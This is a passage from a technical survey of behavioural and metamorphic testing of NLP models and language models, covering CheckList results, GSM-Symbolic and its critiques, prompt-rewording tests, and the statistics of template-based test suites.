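| Swap two neighbouring letters (INV) | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random link or user name (INV) | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name (INV) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name (INV) | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add praise (DIR) | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Add an insult (DIR) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

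The random links and user names changed about a quarter of Amazon's answers. Adding an insult like "You are lame." made Google's score for the tweet more positive by over 0.1 in more than a third of cases. BERT never failed this test, but a classifier that ignored the insult would also pass every time, because the test does not require the score to fall.

Most of these rates are far below those for sentences with a late negation, but those came from a minimum functionality test, which counts wrong answers. An INV test counts answers that change, so it misses cases where a model misreads a sentence and gives the same wrong answer both times.

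On the duplicate-question task, a typo changed 18.2% of BERT's answers and 12.0% of RoBERTa's. Replacing a name with the same new name in both questions changed 11.8% of BERT's answers and 9.4% of RoBERTa's. When the researchers replaced the name in only one question, so that the pair should no longer count as duplicates, BERT failed 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%, because they gave the names too little weight. In another test, the researchers kept a question's first word and its names and had RoBERTa fill in the rest. BERT then failed 30.0% of the time and RoBERTa 32.8%, apparently because they gave matching names too much weight.

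Swapping the order of the two questions changed only 4.4% of BERT's answers and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. These failures are the least open to dispute, because if question A duplicates question B, then B also duplicates A, so one of the two answers must be wrong. In the reading task, a typo in the question changed 11.6% of answers. In one case, misspelling "duty" as "udty" changed the answer from 7 million to 5 million.

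### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm occurs when the change alters the right answer and the tester doesn't notice. Suppose a program swaps city names in a natural language inference dataset and expects every answer to stay the same. One premise is "The conference takes place in Paris", and its hypothesis is "The conference takes place in France". A model answers "entailment". The program then changes "Paris" to "Rome", and the model answers "contradiction". The test records a failure because the answer changed, even though both answers are right.

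The swap is harmless in most pairs, so a tester who checks only a few may miss the problem. A similar problem occurs with computer code. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of tools for finding software defects, in which many published edits that were meant to preserve a program's behaviour changed it.

These tests miss a failure when the model is wrong in the same way both times. For example, a classifier that reacts to the word "awful" labels the sentence "I thought the flight to Denver would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative, with a probability of 0.97. When the tester changes "Denver" to "San Jose", the probability of negative is 0.96. The answer has hardly changed, so the case passes even though both answers are wrong, and it would keep passing with fifty other cities.

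A program that labels every text "negative" passes every INV test, so testers also need some cases with known answers. Zheng and colleagues point out the same limit in tests for hallucination, where a model states something false as fact. A consistency test will not catch a model that confidently repeats the same false claim however the question is worded.

### Deciding whether two free-form answers agree

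A classifier returns a label, so it is easy to check whether two answers match. A prompted model may word the same answer differently, replying "Santiago" to one version of a question and "The capital of Chile is Santiago." to the other. The simplest fix is to have the model choose from set options, such as "yes" and "no". For generated code, the tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. For an agent that books flights, the tester can check whether both runs ended with the same booking, regardless of what the agent wrote along the way.

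Ordinary prose is harder. A common method uses a second language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of answers with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The tester treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity score is above some threshold. If she raises the threshold, more INV cases fail, even though the model is the same. As Terragni observes, the similarity score becomes part of the test oracle, so errors in the score are counted as errors by the model.

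Counting any difference between two answers as a change can also inflate the failure rate. *Position* (2026), a paper on how chatbots choose websites to cite, compares the sites cited in answers to a query and to a reworded version of it. It counts an answer as changed unless the two sets of sites are identical. By this rule, rewording changed 13.3% of GPT-4o's answers, 83.3% of GPT-5.4's and 100% of those from three Gemini models. The paper also measures the distance between the sets on a scale from 0, for identical sets, to 1, for sets with no site in common. On that scale GPT-5.4 averaged 0.686 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.680, so the two models changed their sources to about the same extent, even though their rates under the strict rule were 83.3% and 100%.

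### Half a million tests on three models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho et al., 2025) is the broadest application of the method to prompted models. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations covering 24 tasks. The most common requirement was that the answer stay the same after the change.

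The 36 relations they tested covered four tasks, with 1,000 inputs per task from standard datasets. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as typing errors. Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases, even though it was one of the three models tested. The other two were a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The paper reports 561,267 tests, but the counts in its table of results by relation add up to 549,548.

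The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied more between tasks: 12% for answering questions about a passage, 17% for natural language inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for relation extraction, in which the model names the relation between two people or things in a text. It varied even more from one change to another, as these examples show.

| Change | What should happen | Failure rate |
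|---|---|---|
| Swap two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | The relation reverses | 80% |
| Add keyboard mistakes | Same answer | 21% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same answer | 19% |
| Add an unrelated sentence at the end | Same answer | 11% |
| Change the capitalisation | Same answer | 10% |
| Combine "A implies B" and "B implies C" | A does not contradict C | 0% |

The last relation is easy to satisfy, because either "entailment" or "neutral" will do. The average of 18% therefore depends on which 36 relations the researchers chose, much as a template's failure rate depends on its lexicons.

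#### How many of the failures were real

The researchers checked a sample of violations by hand (967 according to the main text, 937 according to the introduction) and found that about 62% were real faults. They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed constantly. The estimated average rate of real faults, 11%, is therefore rough.

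Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One program turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a careful reader might also fail to understand. Many of the other false alarms came from the way answers were compared. In question answering, 31% occurred because the comparison did not treat "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

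Cho and colleagues also measured missed failures, which they could do because their datasets had gold labels:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the metamorphic test flagged just over a quarter of these wrong answers (10% of all tests). Relation extraction inflates the share of missed errors, because its gold labels reject some correct answers. But even in natural language inference, where the model picks one of three labels, the tests flagged only about a fifth of the wrong answers. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the metamorphic relation failed. These failures include faults that the labelled data could not reveal, because they appeared only after the edit.

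The researchers ran the 99,099 failing tests nine more times to see how far chance explained the failures. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. The researchers conclude that random variation is not a major concern, though more than a third of the tests failed in half of the runs or fewer.

Repeating a test does not filter out false alarms either, because a badly edited question, such as one about the "apitpul" of Chile, is equally confusing every time. Among the violations the researchers traced to a bad edit, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

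Terragni suggests that teams run the same suite whenever they change the model or the prompt, and look for a rise in the failure rate. This use depends less on each alarm being right. Many of the bad edits will cause false alarms both before and after the change, so a rise in the failure rate is more informative than the rate itself.

### Tests of in-context learning

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList's capabilities to test in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt without further training. They edited 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes-or-no questions by hand, except for typos, which they added with a script. They gave the edited texts to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with no worked examples, one, or several.

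The two answers were related as expected in 74% to 94% of the sentiment cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of edit. For the questions, the range was 60% to 88%, or 64% to 98% when the prompt included relevant background facts. Worked examples did not consistently change the question results. With 50 cases, a pass rate of 84% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most of the differences between prompts are too small to interpret.

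Some of the failures are clearly real faults in the models. Gemini answered "yes" when asked whether the US Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but "no" when the question contained the misspelling "scleorsis". GPT-4o said that an anchovy born in 2020 could not survive the 25th US census, then reversed its answer when the researchers rephrased the question to begin "Considering an anchovy born in 2020".

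Other failures may be false alarms. The formal rule for negation is that the answer should reverse after the edit. One edit changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" The right answer to both questions is "no", so a model that answers both correctly breaks the rule. On the questions without background facts, negation had the lowest pass rates (60% to 68%), and edits like this one could partly explain this.

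The fairness edits have a similar weakness. GPT-4o changed its answer to a question about seating every Chief Justice of the United States on a Boeing 737 when the question was limited to female Chief Justices. Racharak and colleagues present this as a possible sign of bias, but no woman had held the office, so the edited question rests on a false assumption and has no obvious right answer. They also count it as an error that a model labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, though many readers would hear the second as a complaint.

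### Rewording the prompt

The input to a prompted model has two parts, the text i and the instructions p. Cho and colleagues changed the text and left the instructions alone. A prompt-rewording test does the reverse and requires

f(i, p) ≈ f(i, T(p))

where T(p) gives the same instructions in other words. Testers use several kinds of rewording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) has five, which include paraphrasing the prompt, putting it into legal, academic or casual style, and adding typos and irregular spacing.

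A reworded prompt may ask for something slightly different, so some researchers now screen rewordings before using them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies questions that ask a model whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these questions. It was told to preserve the numbers, the setting and the order of the two options, and not to add hazards or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then compared each rewording with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts, and 262 questions remained after this check. The screening reduces the risk of invalid changes, but it doesn't replace a human check because language models may miss the same errors.

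#### When chance looks like a failure

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. The probability that two independent runs disagree is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

An INV test that changed nothing would therefore have a failure rate of 32% on such questions. Making the model always choose the most probable word helps but does not guarantee identical answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied even under that setting.

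The tester can measure the random part by repeating the original prompt. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The researchers ran each of 300 pairs of robot recordings and instructions ten times. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated runs and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, a gap too large for chance alone to explain.

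A model that answers each prompt consistently may still give different answers to two similar prompts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the 20 most important genes from a fixed table. Some models chose nearly the same genes under two similar prompts, while others chose lists with little overlap, even where repeating either prompt gave almost the same list every time. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the request.

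When a model's answers vary a lot, a few runs are not enough to separate the effect of a change from chance. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on the originality of the alien creatures they describe, tested five rewordings of its prompt, with ten answers per model for each. A model's mean score differed between two wordings by an average of 0.49 to 2.38 points, depending on the pair. The models' ranking also differed between wordings, which the paper acknowledges may be partly due to chance.

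### Comparing a change with a harmless one

Testers often use INV tests to look for bias, for example by checking whether a model changes its diagnosis when the patient's gender changes. Yang and colleagues show that such a change may not be a sign of bias, because a model can change its answers about as often when the gender stays the same. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The model was clearly unstable, but these results do not show that it was especially sensitive to gender.

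One proposal is to compare every targeted change with a paraphrase of the same size, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical task, paraphrasing 5% of the words changed 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of the whole text would therefore make the swap look harmless.

Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine a study in which two Llama models appeared to respond to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a larger effect than the matching paraphrases, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. When tested only against random variation, the changes had an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of model, task and change, but 12 of these 14 effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

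The method can still find bias. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.5. But the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more final answers than the paraphrase did, so an INV test that counted only changed labels would have suggested that the model was almost unbiased.

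The comparison depends on the paraphrases not changing the right answer. In a medical case, a small change of wording can make a patient sound less reliable or point to a different diagnosis. If some paraphrases do change the right answer, a targeted change has to have a larger effect to stand out from them, and the tester may overlook a real bias.

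## Benchmark problems turned into templates

An invariance test does not compare replies with the right answer, so it misses a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after a change. A tester can avoid this with arithmetic word problems, because a formula gives the new right answer when the numbers change, and a program can mark every reply. Researchers have used this to turn fixed questions from published benchmarks into templates that produce new questions on demand.

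### From one question to thousands

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of which form the test set. In one problem, somebody has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 14. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses this problem to illustrate its method.

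The tester first marks everything that can change without altering how to solve the problem. Simplified, the template reads: "{name} has {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to {total} toys. How many balls were in the tube?"

She then sets a range for each number. In the published template, x, y and z lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. Finally, she writes the formula for the answer:

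balls = total − (x + y + z)

The program draws random values, computes the answer and discards any draw that breaks a condition. If x, y and z are all 50 and the total is 200, the answer is 50, which is below the minimum, so the program draws again. Other problems need other conditions. If children share sweets equally, for instance, the number of sweets must be divisible by the number of children. Three valid draws from the toy template look like this:

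| Instance | x | y | z | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published question | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Amira's toys | 40 | 25 | 12 | 190 | 113 |
| Jonas's toys | 72 | 18 | 35 | 260 | 135 |
| Mei's toys | 96 | 57 | 88 | 400 | 159 |

A mistake in a template gives every instance a wrong gold label, so Mirzadeh and colleagues ran several checks. They used a program to confirm that the template's text contained none of the original values and that the original numbers produced the original answer. They also read ten random instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

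A fixed question shows only whether a model gets that one instance right. A template also lets the tester measure how much the model's score varies between equivalent instances, and whether the model does better on the published instance than on fresh ones. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, so a model may have memorised the answer "14" during training. That answer is wrong for the fresh instances with Amira, Jonas and Mei, so a model that relies on memory will score lower on them.

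### GSM-Symbolic in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wrote templates for 100 GSM8K test questions and generated 50 instances from each template. They arranged the 5,000 instances into 50 sets, each with one instance of every template. They tested 25 models on these sets and could compare each model's 50 scores with its score on the 100 original questions. The prompt contained eight examples with step-by-step solutions.

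The scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's highest and lowest scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Most models did better on the original problems than on the average fresh set. Replacing only the names changed scores less than replacing the numbers did.

The researchers also made some problems harder by adding clauses. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a price cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and also adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. In another version, called GSM-NoOp, the researchers added a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

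These are some of the 2024 results, in percent correct:

| Model | Originals | Fresh instances | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

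Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The fresh instances are weak evidence for this broad claim, because the accuracy of GPT-4o and o1-mini did not drop on them. o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), also did as well with two more clauses as without them.

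### Sampling error and larger numbers

Part of the variation between sets is ordinary chance. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. On 100 questions, its percentage score then has a standard deviation of

100 × √(p(1 − p) / 100)

For Gemma2-9B-it, which averaged 79.1%, the simple chance model predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation across the 50 sets was lower, at 3.0 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They suggest that the scores varied less because instances of the same template tend to be similarly hard, which the formula does not account for. They also note that p(1 − p) grows as p, the probability of a correct answer, falls towards 0.5, so scores should vary more on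 harder questions whether or not the language model reasons.

The drop from the originals to the fresh instances is also uncertain, because each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on fresh instances. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the fresh instances, and one did significantly better. A joint test on seven models from different families gave some evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family, 0.078 with the smallest).

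Two of those four significant results may come from a copying error. In the original table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the fresh instances, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. The same is true of the two versions of Llama3-8b, which scored 61% and 74%. Gemma-7b's large drop and Llama3-8b's apparent improvement both depend on these duplicated figures.

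In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to their critics by rejecting the chance model. They argue that a pupil who understands a problem should solve it every time, even if a name changes. They show that Gemma2-9B sometimes solves a question but fails a renamed version, and arithmetic slips on larger numbers cannot explain these failures. They also concede that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. The failures on renamed questions are good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but they don't show that it memorised the test.

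The fresh instances also contain larger numbers. The template cannot generate the published toy problem, because the problem's total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below the permitted ranges. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in simple additions, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference between the two estimates was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, and other templates may have ranges closer to the original numbers.

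Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the fresh instances. If a solution has four calculations and any error spoils the answer, the difference between these rates would lower the score by about two points. The score actually fell by about eight, so arithmetic slips probably explain only part of the drop.

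Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. The difference between original and fresh questions was significant for 8 of the 20, before any correction for testing so many models. To see how much the larger numbers mattered, they gave each question a score for the size of its whole numbers:

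γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The published toy problem has a γ of 5.1, and Mei's version has 8.3. When the researchers accounted for γ, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The causes seem to vary. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

None of this rules out memorisation in the other models. With 100 originals, a three-point gain from memorised answers would probably go unnoticed. To detect it, the tester would need templates for more of the published questions. Generating more fresh instances from the existing templates would not help much, because each template has only one published original.

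### An irrelevant clause

Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on questions with an added irrelevant clause than on the originals. Chance and larger numbers cannot explain these results. Phi-3-mini fell from 85% to 18%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

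Some of these clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation. But people usually mention a condition because it matters, so a reader could reasonably leave out the donated items.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests how much this ambiguity matters. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so the post used 945 usable new distracting clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as scores had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. With only those clauses, the models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

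One clause that was kept describes a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. In a rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". Rejecting this clause makes sense because it plausibly changes the points total, so a model that adjusts the score has not made an obvious mistake.

But the filter may also have removed fair questions that were hard. A language model misled by a clause may also label it relevant, and the post reports no human check of the labels. Claude Opus, the second judge, agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5 about which clauses to keep, though the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection. The experiment suggests that plainly irrelevant clauses no longer lower these models' scores, but it can't show how many of Apple's unreleased clauses were ambiguous.

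Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, made another replacement set, this time with people involved, and still found a drop in score for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. For comparison, they wrote neutral, less distracting clauses with the same length and numbers. Without this comparison, the whole drop would be attributed to the misleading content, even though any extra clause with a number might lower a model's score.

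### Reasoning models and harder changes

Newer studies mostly use harder problems, because the best models get nearly all of GSM8K right. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) wrote templates for problems from two American school mathematics contests, the AMC and the harder AIME. One original problem is to find the area of the region defined by ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. To make the template, they replaced each 1 with the variable a and worked out by hand how the answer depends on a.

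They drew up to five instances of each problem and scored the models in two ways. The loose score is the average over all instances, while the strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every instance. These are some of the results for the 2023 AMC problems, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
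| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

The paper's headline figure is an average decline of 47.9% from the score on single problems to the strict score, for the six models with 7 billion parameters. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each instance would solve all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even if it had memorised nothing. The loose score is the fairer comparison, and its average decline was about 15%.

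Strict scoring also explains why the average decline was larger on the 2025 AIME problems (72.9%) than on the 2024 ones (58.8%), even though models had had less time to memorise the newer problems. Strict scores fall further when a model is less reliable on each instance, and Light-R1-7B-DS, the one 7B model for which the paper's text gives both scores, did worse on the 2025 originals (32.7%) than on the 2024 ones (40.8%).

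The strongest reasoning models lose much less. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in May 2025, solved all the original AMC problems and scored 96.4% on the templates, even under strict scoring. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded 130 difficult problems. GPT-5's score fell from 97.69% to 96.92%, a difference of one problem, and a Claude Opus model's fell from 75.38% to 72.11%, or about four problems.

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a model memorised the answer, but a model that has learned to subtract the listed toys from the total will still solve every instance of the toy template. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, which leave the original method usable, from hard changes, which do not. Suppose the toy problem gave no total and instead stated that bouncy balls make up a third of the toys. The other 48 toys are then two thirds of the collection, so there are 24 balls.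 The story has hardly changed, but subtracting from a known total no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* predicts that hard changes may become the main obstacle for models that do well on average. These changes also make the problems harder for people, so a lower score does not by itself prove that the model had memorised the original method.

A model can also be trained on published templates, as RoBERTa was on LoNLI. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from different templates than those in the test. Its score rose slightly on test problems with one added clause but fell on those with two.

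One way to keep a benchmark current is to keep writing templates from new material. *EternalMath* (2026) uses a language model to write them from recent mathematics papers. The model's instructions rule out questions that a solver could answer by putting numbers straight into one of the source paper's formulas. They also exclude proofs and true-or-false questions, because every problem must have a single numerical answer that a program can check.

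## What a template failure rate shows and what it leaves out

A template can produce as many test cases as the tester wants, but more cases do not make its sentences more typical of what people write. If f(k) is a model's failure rate on sentences of kind k, then

failure rate on the suite = Σ s(k) f(k)

error rate in use = Σ u(k) f(k)

where s(k) is that kind's share of the suite and u(k) is its share of the text that users submit. The tester sets s(k), often without meaning to, by the number of words she puts in each lexicon. She rarely knows u(k).

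Suppose one in 2,000 tweets to an airline has a late negation, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The BERT classifier tested in CheckList failed on 84.8% of such sentences, so they would cause about four errors in 10,000 tweets. In a suite where half the cases have a late negation, the same weakness would add 42 percentage points to the failure rate.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' figures, BERT misclassified 8.5% of film-review sentences with a negation and RoBERTa misclassified 6.1%. These error rates are only about one percentage point higher than on the whole dataset, but both models failed far more often on several of the negation templates.

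Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the score on natural sentences can be misleading. The templates isolate the negation, while reviews usually contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion.

One can also conclude that the templates are misleading, because reviewers seldom write sentences with late negations. If BERT failed on these sentences as often in reviews as in the templates, its two results imply that they make up at most a tenth of the reviews' negations (8.5 / 84.8), since a larger share would cause more errors than BERT made in total.

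These conclusions are compatible because they concern different quantities. The 8.5% matters more to someone who will only classify film reviews. A company that moves the classifier to customer complaints changes the weights u(k), so its old accuracy figure no longer applies. The failure rates for each kind of sentence are then more useful, provided the model fails on real sentences of that kind about as often as on the templates.

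### How many independent cases a suite contains

Suppose that a tester draws 200 cases at random from a generator and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level, she solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n test cases drawn at random from a template, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 cases, the bound is about 1.5%. It applies only to sentences the template can produce, so 200 passes on sentences like "I didn't love the food" don't bound the failure rate on sentences where the negation comes near the end.

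If the 200 cases are every sentence the template can produce, the failure rate on those sentences has no sampling error. But the tester is still uncertain how often the model fails on negation in general, because her cases are a small sample of possible wordings and are far from independent. A model that fails one sentence from a template is likely to fail others from it.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the design effect:

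design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective number of cases = total cases / design effect

Here m is the number of cases per template and r is the correlation between the results of cases from the same template. When r is 0, the cases are independent. When r is 1, all the cases from a template pass or fail together, so 200 cases give no more information than one.

With 10 templates of 200 cases each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 2,000 cases are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The table applies the rule of three to the effective number of cases, assuming r = 0.5 and no failures.

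| Templates | Cases per template | Total cases | Effective cases | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 20 | 15% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 15% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 | 1.6% |

Longer lexicons produce more cases per template but barely help, because the effective number of cases cannot exceed the number of templates divided by r. For ten templates, that limit is 20. Writing 90 more templates raises it to 200.

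The value of r matters most when a model passes every case, but the tester can't estimate it from that model's results. She has to use a value estimated from another model that failed some cases. The calculation also treats the templates as a random sample of wordings, but people wrote them, and people tend to think of similar wordings.

### What a pass proves

The three commercial services passed CheckList's fairness test, which uses the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this does not show the services are fair, only that they are not unfair enough to fail such simple sentences. The design effect supports this warning. If r were 0.5, the cases from this one template would provide no more information than two independent cases, and two passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% on other wordings.

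A confirmed failure is conclusive evidence that the model mishandles that sentence. A classifier that labels "I am a black woman" negative has a fault, even if people rarely write that sentence.

Some tests are also nearly impossible to fail. One of CheckList's directional tests puts "I used to think" in front of an opinion and requires that the classifier not become more confident. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) found that their BERT sentiment classifier had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite. It had little room to become more confident, so it could pass even if it ignored the added words. They also question whether confidence is the right thing to measure. A classifier can be highly confident that a mild complaint is negative, so high confidence does not show that the sentiment is strong.

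Testers need to check failures too, because the fault may lie in the suite. CheckList's tests for duplicate questions include pairs that are duplicates, such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", and pairs that are not, such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?". Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the published suite labelled the second group as duplicates, apparently by mistake.

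Ribeiro and colleagues reported that RoBERTa failed 100% of the cases in both groups. With correct labels, this means RoBERTa called every pair in the first group "not duplicates" and every pair in the second group "duplicates", although the sentences have almost the same form. If the labels were already wrong when they ran the test, RoBERTa answered "not duplicates" every time, and its real failure rate on the second group was 0%. Neither paper confirms this second explanation, but it is simpler.

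### Five authors and one model

A failure rate also depends on who writes the templates. *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on an in-house Microsoft classifier for offensive content, a large multilingual model fine-tuned on 481,000 examples. The classifier had an F1 score of 79.9 on an ordinary test set of 10,000 texts. F1 combines the share of offensive texts that it flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

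Five annotators with expertise in English and language technology each wrote 18 to 25 templates, working independently but following the same written guidelines. The guidelines defined the capabilities to test, including insults to individuals and groups, negation, violence, unsafe content such as drug recipes, and robustness to typing errors. No two annotators wrote the same template, and fewer than 0.02% of the sentences generated from the templates appeared in more than one annotator's set.

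The classifier failed on 20% of the cases in one set and 38% in another. Bhatt and colleagues then added 60% of the cases from one set, about 50,000 examples, to the original training data and retrained the model from scratch. They did the same for each of the other sets, which gave five new models. The table shows failure rates in percent, with the F1 score on the ordinary test set in the last column. "Own" marks a model's results on held-out cases from the templates it was trained on.

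| Training data | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 38.0 | 20.1 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 34.1 | 79.9 |
| With set 1 | 4.0 (own) | 12.7 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 13.7 | 79.8 |
| With set 2 | 31.7 | 0.0 (own) | 19.3 | 13.3 | 27.0 | 79.7 |
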